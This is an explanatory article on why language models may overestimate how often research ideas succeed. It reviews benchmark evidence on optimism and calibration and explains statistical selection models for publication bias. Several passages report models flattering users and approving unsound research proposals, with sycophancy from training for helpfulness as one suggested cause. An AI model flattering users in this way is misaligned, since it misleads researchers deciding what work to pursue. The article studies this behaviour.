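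Scale seems to help much less with information that writers almost always leave out. Kamath and colleagues studied models that combine images and text. Captions rarely give positions or counts, or mention what is absent from a picture. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, describe a spatial relation, and 0.1% contain a meaningful negation. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not teach models to reason about positions, counts or absences. Models did improve at this when they were trained on text from annotators who had been asked for the omitted information.

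A literature without null results is much like an image caption that doesn't mention the absence of parrots. Adding more text doesn't fix the omission in either case, because ten times as much text from the same filter has the same share of positive results. The case for optimism depends on explicit statements about success rates and on whether a model can infer what is missing.

### Reasoning about missing evidence

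A model that can define publication bias may still fail to allow for it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin et al., 2024) tested 20 models for survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes alone. Each test described successful and failed cases, such as projects, and a trait that 90–95% of each group shared. One version of the prompt gave the trait's frequency in both groups, and the other gave it only for the successes. The model then rated, on a seven-point scale, how important the trait was for telling successes from failures.

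The score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. The average was 0.41, and some of the largest models did worst, with 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 0.12 for the smallest Llama. But the test penalises a sensible response. A model that sees both frequencies should rate the trait 1, because it is plainly useless. If the model sees only the successes, it can't tell whether the trait is useful, and might cautiously choose the midpoint, 4. Those ratings give a score of 0.75, while a weak model that gives the trait the same high rating both times scores 0. The high scores of large models may therefore partly reflect better use of the complete data.

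*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a more convincing test because it ends in a measurable outcome. A model designs a drone by choosing how well to protect each component, and receives damage reports only for drones that survive. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect, so many of the survivors have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna makes drones less likely to survive, although it looks like the obvious remedy. The model can test designs on 200 drones before it submits a final design.

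None of the 30 models reached the best achievable survival rate, which was 78–85% depending on the scenario. The best model averaged 68%. When Chen and colleagues removed the selection from the data, average survival rose from 64% to 73% for models that worked in several steps, and from 65% to 73% for models that answered in one. Using more computation for reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the causes. Newer models may do better, but these were recent enough to suggest that general ability isn't sufficient for this skill.

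Warning a model that its evidence may be unreliable can also backfire. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model judges which of two urns a chip came from. The model gets one chip directly and a report of another from a participant who tells the truth 80% of the time, a figure the prompt omits. If 70% of the chips in one urn are red and 70% in the other are blue, a red chip multiplies the odds of the red urn by 2.3, and a report of a red chip should multiply them by 1.6. Once the models had settled on a reliability for the report, they combined the evidence almost correctly. But they sometimes treated the report as worthless, and a warning that reports can be inaccurate roughly doubled how often they did so.

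That experiment is mainly about how models treat people from different groups, and unreliable testimony is a different problem from missing testimony. Still, it suggests that a vague instruction to "consider publication bias" could lead a model to discard the literature when it should discount it. To know how much to discount, a model needs a selection ratio, and none of these three tests provides one. Recognising that a question calls for the correction and choosing a plausible ratio are harder than dividing the published odds by ρ.

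### Optimism from later training

Before companies release a base model as a chatbot, they train it further on examples of good responses, and then usually with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores from people or an automatic grader. If people who share an idea give encouraging replies higher scores, this training can make the model's forecasts more optimistic even if the original text was unfiltered. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier work that found side effects of such training, including flattery and, in models trained to be friendly, lower accuracy.

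This kind of optimism differs from overconfidence, which pushes forecasts towards 0 or 100%. Kalai and colleagues blame overconfidence partly on tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so that guessing always has a better expected score. If an idea has a 20% chance of success, overconfidence could lower the forecast to 5%, while a filtered literature would raise it.

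The evidence on how later training affects calibration is mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models lost their calibration after reinforcement learning, and that base models also lost it when they reasoned step by step before answering. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model trained on examples and then with reinforcement learning, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in another model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Further training to follow instructions made little difference on the population statistics that Plečko and colleagues used. None of these results concerns the success of new ideas, so they don't show how much optimism later training adds to predictions about it.

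The two causes should produce different patterns of optimism. Optimism from a filtered corpus should already be present in the base model and should increase with a field's selection ratio. Optimism from training for helpfulness should appear only after that training, and should be stronger when users present an idea as their own than when they attribute it to a stranger. It should also appear on questions where the literature is unfiltered.

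Ignoring later training would distort any estimate of the pass-through. Suppose the base rate is 20%, ρ is 10, and a base model forecasts 44%, which implies a λ of 0.5. If training for helpfulness raises the forecast to 60%, anyone who tests only the finished chatbot will calculate a λ of 0.78. Correcting the corpus would remove less of the optimism than that figure implies.

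## Do current models overestimate how often ideas work?

Most tests of language models on research ideas find that the models are too optimistic. Models approve weak proposals and predict effects about twice as large as the real ones. But these tests rarely require models to estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed, and none isolates the effect of training on filtered text.

### Approving research proposals

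The largest test of how models judge research plans is *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose submissions and reviews are public. *SoundnessBench* started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed about soundness, which they score separately from overall merit. It labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. That left 1,099 papers, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

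A language model then reduced each paper to its hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. Ho and colleagues showed these proposals to 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to rate the soundness of each as low or high. In the standard prompt, they asked for a structured assessment. In a strict prompt, they told the model to answer "low" unless the idea and the design were clearly strong.

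Reviewers had read the whole paper, so good results may have made a design look better to them than it was. As a check, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals using the same text the models saw. The table gives averages across the 12 models. Its last two columns combine the published error rates with the number of proposals in each class.

| Labels and prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | All proposals approved | Proposals labelled sound |
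|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 84% | 58% |
| Reviewers, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 29% | 58% |
| Experts, standard | 64.8% | 91.1% | 72% | 26% |
| Experts, strict | 15.0% | 32.5% | 20% | 26% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved nearly three quarters of the unsound proposals. With the strict prompt, they rejected most of the unsound proposals but also most of the sound ones. The average of the share of unsound proposals rejected and the share of sound proposals approved was 59% for the standard prompt and 58% for the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. The strict wording made the models approve fewer proposals but barely changed their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

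Individual models reacted very differently to the strict prompt. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under the standard prompt, rejecting 65% of the unsound proposals and approving 75% of the sound ones, but under the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, rejecting 72% of the unsound proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones. Companies have since released stronger models, which may have a better balance.

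The published scores imply that the experts called 86 of the 327 proposals sound, that the reviewers called 119 sound, and that the two agreed on 260. Since only one expert read each proposal, some of the models' apparent errors are probably cases on which competent people differ. But such disagreement can't explain much of the models' optimism, because they still approved 63% of the unsound proposals among the 260 on which experts and reviewers agreed.

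Some models may have seen the papers or their reviews in training. A model that had memorized a bad review should reject the proposal, so memorization would tend to make models look less optimistic than they are. Ho and colleagues also tested the 2026 submissions separately, using models whose training data ended before September 2025. These models approved 77% of the unsound proposals, compared with 74% on the full set. Masking the names of methods changed the approval rates by about one percentage point.

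The models did respond to the proposals' content. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It caught these glaring mismatches but missed the subtler faults of real proposals. An agent that looked up earlier papers before scoring each idea wasn't much better. With a cut-off of 8 out of 10, it approved 66% of the unsound proposals and 73% of the sound ones, and with a cut-off of 6 it approved everything.

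A proposal is sound here if its planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis, whether or not the idea works. For example, a well-run trial of a useless drug is sound, even though the drug fails. Comparing a new method with a weak baseline is unsound, but the method will usually "succeed". A model could therefore call 84% of proposals sound and still correctly forecast that 20% of them will beat the best existing method. The benchmark is good evidence that models approve bad plans, which matters to anyone choosing what to run, but it doesn't estimate the base rate of success or the pass-through, λ.

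### Predicting the size of effects

Tests that use survey experiments come closer, because they compare a model's prediction with an actual result. For a study published in *Nature* in 2026, the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues assembled 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples, like those TESS runs. The experiments covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a person, the message that person would have read and the survey question, and asked how the person would respond. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions.

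The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. In the *Nature* version, the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain this result. A second archive held 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many interventions at once. Correlations were lower for these effects, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

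The predicted effects were also too large, at around twice the real size according to a commentary on the study by the economist Steve Bickley. This error can't be detected from the correlation, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. GPT-4 was good at telling larger effects from smaller ones but poorly calibrated about their size.

An inflated effect is not yet an inflated success rate, but under the usual definition of success one leads to the other. A study's average z-value is proportional to the size of the effect, so anyone who doubles the effect doubles the average z-value too:

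| True average z-value | True chance of significance | Chance if the effect is doubled | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 52% | 5-fold |
| 2 | 52% | 98% | 44-fold |

A forecaster who doubled every effect would therefore badly overestimate how many studies succeed. But the error in the odds would depend on each study's power, whereas a filter with a fixed selection ratio multiplies the odds by the same amount for every study, so we can't convert "twice as large" into a value of λ without knowing more about the studies.

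Laboratory psychology shows a similar pattern. *Can AI replace human subjects?* used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 experiments from leading journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. However, only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were above the upper end of the original study's confidence interval. GPT-4 also produced significant results for 72% of the effects that the original studies reported as null.

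Those comparisons use published effects, which a filter had probably already inflated. A model that had only learned the published record would produce effects of about the same size. GPT-4's effects were larger, so something other than the filter must have added to them.

Models sometimes underestimate effects, even when they simulate human subjects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who took part in a test of 11 messages and exercises about climate change. On a 100-point scale, the models missed the true effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on average, about twice the error of simple regressions fitted to human answers. GPT-4o-mini tended to overestimate changes in attitude in the three interventions that Li and Ji examined most closely, but for one of them, an exercise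 about the participant's future self, it underestimated the effect on behaviour.

Li and Ji also found that adding examples of similar people's answers to the prompt brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with climate action in people (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A model that overstates the link between opinions and actions will overestimate how much a message that changes only opinions affects behavior.

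### Human forecasters

People also overestimate effect sizes. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts. Much like GPT-4, forecasters overestimated effects on average in the 66 projects with results, but their average forecast was a fairly good guide to which effects would be larger.

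The other 34 projects had no results to analyse. Some were presumably unfinished, but if null results took longer to appear than strong ones, the true overestimate is bigger than the measured one.

Academics did slightly better than other forecasters, but expertise in the particular field made no difference. If human optimism came mainly from reading a filtered literature, specialists might do worse than outsiders because they read more of it. But specialists also hear about unpublished failures, so the two influences could cancel out.

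GPT-4's accuracy in the *Nature* study was similar to that of pooled human forecasts, and Bickley reports that combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. A researcher who asks a model instead of colleagues may not be getting more optimistic advice.

### Proposing null results

Models also seem unlikely to predict that something will have no effect. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the research question and background from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked 26 models to propose hypotheses, without showing them the preprint authors' hypotheses. The models were ordinary chat models, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and two research agents with web search.

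A classifier then identified null hypotheses, or explicit claims of no effect, relationship or difference. Scientists rarely propose these, and every model proposed them even less often. The abstract makes the stronger claim that no model proposes them spontaneously. Web search didn't help. Bao and colleagues think the simplest explanation is the file drawer, the habit of leaving failed studies unpublished, which gives models few null claims to learn from.

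That explanation is plausible, but the result doesn't test it. People who ask for a hypothesis normally want something interesting, and scientists mostly answer with a positive claim too. A model can also propose an effect without expecting it. For example, it could propose that a drug reduces scarring and, if asked, give the idea a 10% chance of being right.

Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate ideas, including the probability that each was true, and compared the ratings with those of the scientists whose papers supplied the questions. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The models' ratings bunched in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely spread them out. A reader who took these scores at face value would think nearly every idea was fairly promising. But the scientists' ratings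 are also opinions, and nobody ran the experiments, so we don't know whose average was closer to the truth.

The same team found a possible feedback effect in 39 million papers from medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with a null claim had been rising for years, then fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the reversal, but if they did, later models will train on text that is more heavily filtered than today's.

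### Poor forecasts that may not be optimistic

For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment to about 80% on those they thought predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% even when they reported very high confidence.

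That is overconfidence, which can occur without optimism. People aren't always better at knowing which forecasts to trust. Among DellaVigna and Vivalt's forecasters, higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would perform on 13 datasets. The algorithms infer from data which variables cause which others. Each model gave a range for each of four measures of performance, and the researchers ran every algorithm 100 times on each dataset to find the true average. The models' ranges contained that average 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than random, at 39.4%.

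How often the ranges were right doesn't show whether the models were optimistic, because a range can miss by being too high or too low. Venkatesh and colleagues nevertheless infer from part of these results that models overestimate true findings and underestimate false ones, as if repeating flattering summaries of benchmark results. Their evidence is that the ranges were right more often for recall, the share of real causal links that an algorithm finds, than for precision, the share of its claimed links that are real.

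The models got 17.7% of ranges correct on well-known datasets and 11.7% on artificial ones made for the study, which suggests they were relying partly on remembered results. If so, their forecasts could share any bias in published results. For precision and recall, the study already has the data to check whether the forecasts were too high, by averaging the signed difference between the middle of each range and the true value.

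### Forecasts that were too low

Frontier models stated probabilities that were too low on EDB-Bio, a benchmark of biological hypotheses balanced so that half are correct. This counts against the claim that models say yes to everything. Because the models gave probabilities, the result is also more relevant to base rates than a verdict of "sound" or "unsound" would be.

A model that is too pessimistic on a balanced benchmark can still be too optimistic about real ideas. In the earlier example with a base rate of 20%, a model with λ at 0.5 would give a typical idea 44%. If the model couldn't tell the ideas apart, its average forecast would be six points too low on a test set in which half were correct. To find out whether a model overestimates how often ideas work, we have to test it on ideas in the proportions in which people try them, which few datasets preserve. SoundnessBench has a similar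 limitation, because its 58% share of sound proposals depends on how Ho and colleagues chose the papers.

### Rival explanations

No study has isolated the effect of filtered training text on models' estimates of success rates. Doing so would require comparing models trained on more and less filtered versions of the same text, or checking whether one model overestimates success more in fields with higher selection ratios. The existing evidence is indirect and consistent with several causes.

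The filter is strong enough to produce the doubling in the *Nature* study, though this doesn't show that it did. If journals print only significant results in the expected direction, published effects are larger than true ones, because a study of a small effect reaches significance only when chance exaggerates it. With a true average z-value of 1, the published estimates would average about 2.5 times the true effect. With a true average of 2, they would average about 1.4 times the true effect. A model that learned typical effect sizes from such a literature would overestimate them by roughly as much as the study found.

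SoundnessBench gives less support to the idea that filtered text causes the overestimates. ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so criticism of weak designs is easier to find in machine learning than in most fields. The models tested were still lenient. They may have seen too few of these reviews to make a difference, and the rejected papers still argue that their methods work.

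Agreeableness from later training doesn't explain the optimism of Qwen3.5-35B. Ho and colleagues compared the model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Under the standard prompt, the base model approved 81.0% of the unsound proposals and the trained one 80.8%. Larger models in the same family approved more of the unsound proposals, from 69% at 2 billion parameters to 81% at 35 billion.

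This is the best evidence so far that a model's optimism can start in pretraining, but it comes from one family of models. Pretraining text also has sources of optimism other than missing failures. For example, authors praise their own methods, and recent web text may include a lot of writing by agreeable chatbots.

Agreeableness could also inflate apparent success rates in simulations, where the model plays a research subject instead of judging a user's idea. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* lists sycophantic answers among the faults of simulated subjects. If a simulated person agrees with whatever they have just read, every persuasive message tested on them will appear to work.

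One instruction lowered the approval rate in SoundnessBench from 84% to 29%. A change that large makes it hard to say that a model has one fixed estimate of how often ideas work, which the prompt only reveals. Part of the problem is that "high" and "low" have no agreed boundary, so the prompt ends up setting one. Asking for a probability, as Wagner and Abend recommend, at least gives the answer a fixed meaning. Nobody has shown whether stated probabilities of success would vary less under the same two instructions.

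A model may also have learned optimism directly from people. Grant applications, research plans and the introductions to papers are full of hopeful predictions, and DellaVigna and Vivalt's results suggest that such predictions are too high on average. A model trained to imitate them would overestimate effects even if every failed study had been published. This cause is particularly hard to separate from the filter, because the filter probably contributes to human optimism too. Restoring the missing failures to the training text might not fully correct the model, because the hopeful predictions would still be there.

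The last candidate, that simulated people resemble each other too much, applies only when models simulate research subjects. Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that artificial survey respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* also cites earlier work in which simulated respondents varied too little and showed inflated effects.

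Psychologists often report an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 4 points and the standard deviation is 20, which gives an effect of 0.2. If the simulated people also move by 4 points but their standard deviation is only 10, the effect is 0.4, twice as large even though the average change is the same. For a sample of the same size, the z-value also doubles, so small differences that would be null results in a human sample become significant. This could explain much of what happened when GPT-4 replaced the participants in psychology experiments, including the effects that were larger than the published ones.

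Too little variation in simulated answers wouldn't by itself inflate an effect measured in points on the survey's own scale. The simulated people would also have to shift their answers further than real people do, perhaps because a message that sways a minority of real readers sways nearly all of the simulated ones. Neither problem arises when a researcher describes an idea and asks a model for its chance of success, so the inflation found in simulations may be a poor guide to the error in the model's estimate.

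## How do selection models estimate what is missing?

A positive share of 71% fits a base rate of 20% with a ρ of 10 and a base rate of 50% with a ρ of 2.5 equally well. Collecting more papers from the same journals would only make the estimate of 71% more precise. To choose between the two explanations, a meta-analyst has to look at the sizes of the published results, find information outside the published record, or assume a value for ρ.

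### What the successes reveal about the failures

Published successes help estimate how many failures are missing, because a field whose significant results mostly fall just past the significance threshold must also have many studies that fail. Suppose every study in a field has a z-value that would average 1 over many repetitions. About 17% of the studies will then pass 1.96, the threshold for p below 0.05, and only about 34% of those will also pass 2.58, the threshold for p below 0.01. If the average is instead 2.8, which corresponds to 80% power, about 73% of the significant results will pass 2.58.

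A reader who has only 100 significant results can therefore estimate how many nonsignificant ones are missing. If 34 of the 100 have z-values above 2.58, power was about 17% and about 490 results should be missing. If 73 do, only about 25 should be missing. This estimate relies on knowing that chance scatters z-values around their average in a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, so it can't be made from bare statements that a method "worked", which provide no z-values.

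The same reasoning can distinguish between explanations that fit the count equally well. Suppose 67% of 1,000 published results are significant. This could be because z-values average 1 and significant results are ten times as likely to be published as others, or because z-values average 2.4 and there is no filter.

| z-value | Average 1, ρ = 10 | Average 2.4, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 63 | 8 |
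| 0 to 1.96 | 267 | 322 |
| 1.96 to 2.58 | 443 | 241 |
| Above 2.58 | 227 | 429 |

Both columns contain 670 significant results, but the filtered literature has far more of them just above the threshold of 1.96. In that literature, results just above the threshold are also ten times as common as results just below it.

### The step-function model

A selection model has two parts (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016, *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*). The data model describes the results researchers would report without a filter, and the second part, also called the selection model, describes how the filter changes them. The earliest version, from 1984, assumed that every study measured the same effect and that only significant results were published. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) relaxed both assumptions. It let true effects vary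 between studies, and it modeled the chance of publication as a step function, which stays constant over a range of p-values and then jumps.

In the data model, true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A study with standard error s adds its own sampling error, so before filtering its estimate y comes from a normal distribution f(y) with mean μ and variance τ² + s². The filter gives each result a weight w(y), its relative chance of publication. The probability density of a published result is then

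g(y) = f(y) w(y) / A, where A = ∫ f(y) w(y) dy.

The normalising term A is the average weight of all the results the study could have had. In the example where z-values average 1, significant results have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, so A is 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.1, or 0.25. The filter raises the share of significant results from 17% to 0.17/0.25, or 67%.

To fit the model, a computer multiplies the densities of all the published results together and searches for the values of μ, τ and w that maximise the product, called the likelihood. Raising the weight for nonsignificant results makes each published failure more probable, but it also raises the normalising term, A, which makes each published success less probable. The best weight balances these two effects. With enough results from the example, the search would find an average of 1 and a weight of 0.1. The 330 published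 failures would then represent 3,300 actual failures, giving 670 successes in 3,970 attempts, or 17%.

The simplest version in common use has three parameters: μ, τ and a single weight, equal to 1/ρ, for nonsignificant results. McShane and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for behavioural research, where journals publish some null results and effects nearly always vary between studies. A 1995 extension by Vevea and Hedges lets the average effect depend on study characteristics, so that laboratory and field experiments, for example, can have different means.

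Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change g(y), because the number cancels out. Rufibach (2018), in *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis*, stresses that the estimated weights are therefore only relative, and analysts usually set the weight for significant results to 1. Relative weights are enough to estimate a base rate, but not to count the missing studies. The example's total of 3,970 attempts assumes that journals printed every significant result, and if they printed only half, there were about 7,900 attempts.

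Meta-analysts usually estimate only μ, the average effect. Finding the base rate also requires calculating how often studies would have been significant without the filter. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) makes this calculation for fitted selection models and also derives an expected number of missing studies.

### Choosing the form of the filter

A selection model with a single step gives a result with p = 0.06 the same chance of publication as one with p = 0.60. This assumption is convenient but probably wrong for many journals. Analysts can add more steps or use a smooth curve, and the choice can greatly affect the estimate.

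Viechtbauer (2020), in *Selection models for publication bias in meta-analysis*, fitted several selection models to the same 37 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer. Without correction, the pooled odds ratio was 1.20, meaning that exposure raised the odds of cancer by about 20%. Three models with smooth selection curves lowered it to 1.15, 1.11 and 1.02. A step function with five levels lowered it to 1.00, which means no effect. Under that model, a study with a one-sided p-value above 0.5 (a result in the unexpected direction) was about 1/23 as likely to be published as a clearly significant one.

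Rufibach proposes letting the data determine the shape of the selection function, provided that a higher p-value never improves a study's chance of being selected. This rules out some odd estimates, but it still assumes that the results were normally distributed before selection. As Rufibach puts it, "selection models must substitute assumptions for data that are missing."

In the model developed by the statistician John Copas, publication can depend on more than the p-value. Suppose two studies both have a z-value of 1.5, one with 100 participants and the other with 10,000. A step function gives them the same chance of publication, but an editor might well accept the large one and reject the small one. In Copas's model, each study has an unobserved score that depends on its standard error and a random component, and journals publish the study if its score is above zero. The random component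 can be correlated with the study's sampling error, so that small studies are more likely to be published if their estimates are large by chance.

This is more realistic, but the published results contain little information about the extra parameters. Many combinations fit those results about equally well, from a strong filter with a small effect to a weak filter with a larger one. McShane and colleagues note that analysts therefore mostly fix some of the parameters and see how the answer changes. *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model* (2025) says that the difficulty of fitting the model has hindered its wider use, but also cites a finding that the model gave a useful summary in 80% of meta-analyses.

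### Replications and differences in precision

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, proved that two kinds of data can determine the relative chance of publication without assuming a particular curve.

Replications are one such source. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies whose z-values average 1, then repeat each one with the same sample size. In about 140 cases only the original is significant, and in about 140 only the repeat is, because the two runs differ only in their order. If journals then filter the originals with a ρ of 10, they publish all 140 of the cases where only the original is significant, but only 14 of the cases where only the repeat is. The ratio of 140 to 14 is the selection ratio.

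Andrews and Kasy show that the rate of successful replication can be anywhere from 2.5% to nearly 100% even with no filter, so it can't substitute for this method. The method needs the original and replication estimates for each study, and some of the original results must be nonsignificant. It also assumes that selection depends only on the original result, which holds if the replicators publish everything they find.

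Andrews and Kasy applied the method to replications of 18 economics experiments, though for practical reasons they still assumed a step function and a particular distribution of effects. They estimated the weight for nonsignificant results at 0.029, which makes ρ about 34. But this estimate is based on only two nonsignificant original results and has a standard error of 0.027. A weight one standard error higher would make ρ about 18. The replicators had also picked an important significant finding from each paper, so ρ reflects their selection as well as the journals'.

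Selection models can also use differences in precision between studies. If the true effects in small and large studies have the same distribution, the small studies' estimates should look like the large studies' estimates with extra noise. When small studies with estimates near zero are scarcer than this predicts, the filter has presumably removed the missing ones, and the size of the gap at each z-value shows how strongly it filters there. On the economics experiments, this approach gave a weight of 0.038, or a ρ of 26, without using the replications.

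The agreement is encouraging, but the assumption behind the second approach can easily fail. Researchers who expect a small effect often recruit more people, so large studies may find smaller effects even when every study is published. The assumption is most plausible for a set of studies on one question. Andrews and Kasy relied on it for studies of the minimum wage, where those that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those with insignificant results. For studies of deworming and children's weight, insignificant results seemed to be overrepresented, though the estimate was too imprecise to show that significance affected publication.

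### Z-curve

Z-curve was designed for literatures whose studies address different questions, where an average effect would mean little. Bartoš and Schimmack (2022), in *Z-curve 2.0*, ignore nonsignificant results because nobody knows how journals chose the few that appear. They fit the absolute values of the significant z-values as a mixture of seven groups of studies, whose average z-values are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6 and whose power runs from 5% to almost 100%. The fit estimates the share of significant results from each group, and the group's power is used to estimate how many attempts it took to produce those results.

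Suppose half of 100 significant results come from the group with an average of 1 and 17% power, and half from the group with an average of 3 and 85% power. The first 50 would take about 294 attempts (50/0.17) and the other 50 about 59 (50/0.85). That makes 353 attempts for 100 significant results, so the expected discovery rate, the base rate of significance, is 28%. If 80% of the results in journals are significant, the odds of significance are 4 in journals and 0.39 across all attempts, which gives a ρ of about 10.

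Most of those attempts belong to the weak group, so the estimate depends heavily on the results closest to the threshold. If 10 of the 50 weak successes came from studies of nonexistent effects, with 5% power, they alone would represent 200 attempts, and the discovery rate would fall to 20%. But the number of results above 2.58 would change by only one or two in 100. Detecting such a small difference requires a very large set of z-values.

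Z-curve assumes that journals don't choose among significant results. It doesn't require true effects to follow a normal distribution or journals to treat p = 0.06 and p = 0.60 alike. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) takes a closely related approach but focuses on what a given z-value implies about the study that produced it, which is closer to what a forecaster needs when judging one idea.

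The discovery rate is about significance, but it also sets limits on how many effects are real. A formula by Sorić gives the largest share of significant results that could be false positives:

(1/EDR − 1) × 0.05/0.95.

When the discovery rate is 20%, at most 21% of significant results can be false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, 35 of the 200 significant results were false positives, or 17.5%. The share would reach 21% only if every real effect had 100% power. In that case, 16% of the attempts would test a real effect, the lowest share possible at this discovery rate. In the example, 30% did. There is no useful upper limit on this share, because a field that tested only real but weak effects could also have a discovery rate of 20%.

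### Averaging over several models

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) fits many models instead of choosing one form of the filter, and gives more weight to those that predicted the data better. Suppose two models start out equally plausible, one implies a base rate of 17% and the other 67%, and the first predicted the data three times as well. The first then gets a weight of 75% and the second 25%, so the averaged base rate is about 30%. This is the right forecast for someone who is unsure which of the two models is correct.

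*Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) includes models with and without an effect, with and without variation between studies, and with and without a filter. The filter can take six step-function forms. The paper also includes PET-PEESE, which fits a line or curve to the relationship between estimates and standard errors to estimate the effect that a study with no sampling error would have found.

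Bartoš and colleagues use the example of nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing the future. An earlier version of RoBMA had only two forms of filter, both of which favoured significant results in either direction. With that version, the data were 98 times as probable if the effect existed as if it didn't. When they added four forms that favour results in the hoped-for direction, the factor fell to 1.9, which is almost no evidence. Averaging across models protects against a bad choice of model only if at least one of them is reasonably good.

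RoBMA also assumes that nonsignificant results are never more likely to be published than significant ones. This is usually sensible, but *Z-Curve Plot* points out that it can bias the estimated number of missing studies upwards, since the estimate can never be below zero. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2025) describes a version for JASP, a free statistics program, that uses the six filters and PET-PEESE by default. *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* extends the method to studies that report several related results, which simpler models wrongly count as independent evidence.

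### Using a registry

A list of attempts makes the problem much easier, even if it doesn't include the results. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (Huang, Morikawa and colleagues, 2021) uses registries of clinical trials, where researchers record a trial and its planned sample size before they start. The analyst has the results and sample sizes of published trials, but only the sample sizes of the rest.

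Selection models give published trials extra weight to account for similar trials that were not published. If trials of a certain kind have a 10% chance of publication, each published one counts as ten. Suppose a registry lists 1,000 trials, and journals have published 169 with significant results and 83 without. If every significant trial was published, the 83 represent the other 831, so their chance of publication was about 10% and the base rate of significance is about 17%. This estimate does not depend on the shape of the distribution of results.

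Some significant trials probably went unpublished too, so the chances of publication for significant and nonsignificant trials are both unknown, and the registry total provides only one equation. Huang and colleagues get a second equation from the sample sizes. They weight each published trial by one divided by its chance of publication, which they assume rises smoothly with the trial's test statistic instead of jumping at a threshold. They estimate that curve by requiring the weighted published trials to match the registry both in number and in the sum of the square roots of their sample sizes. They then take the weighted average of the published results.

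The method gives the wrong answer if the assumed curve has the wrong form, or if researchers never registered some of their trials. When the results of unpublished studies are also available, as with the TESS survey experiments, the analyst can compare publication rates directly and hardly needs a model.

### Assuming a selection ratio

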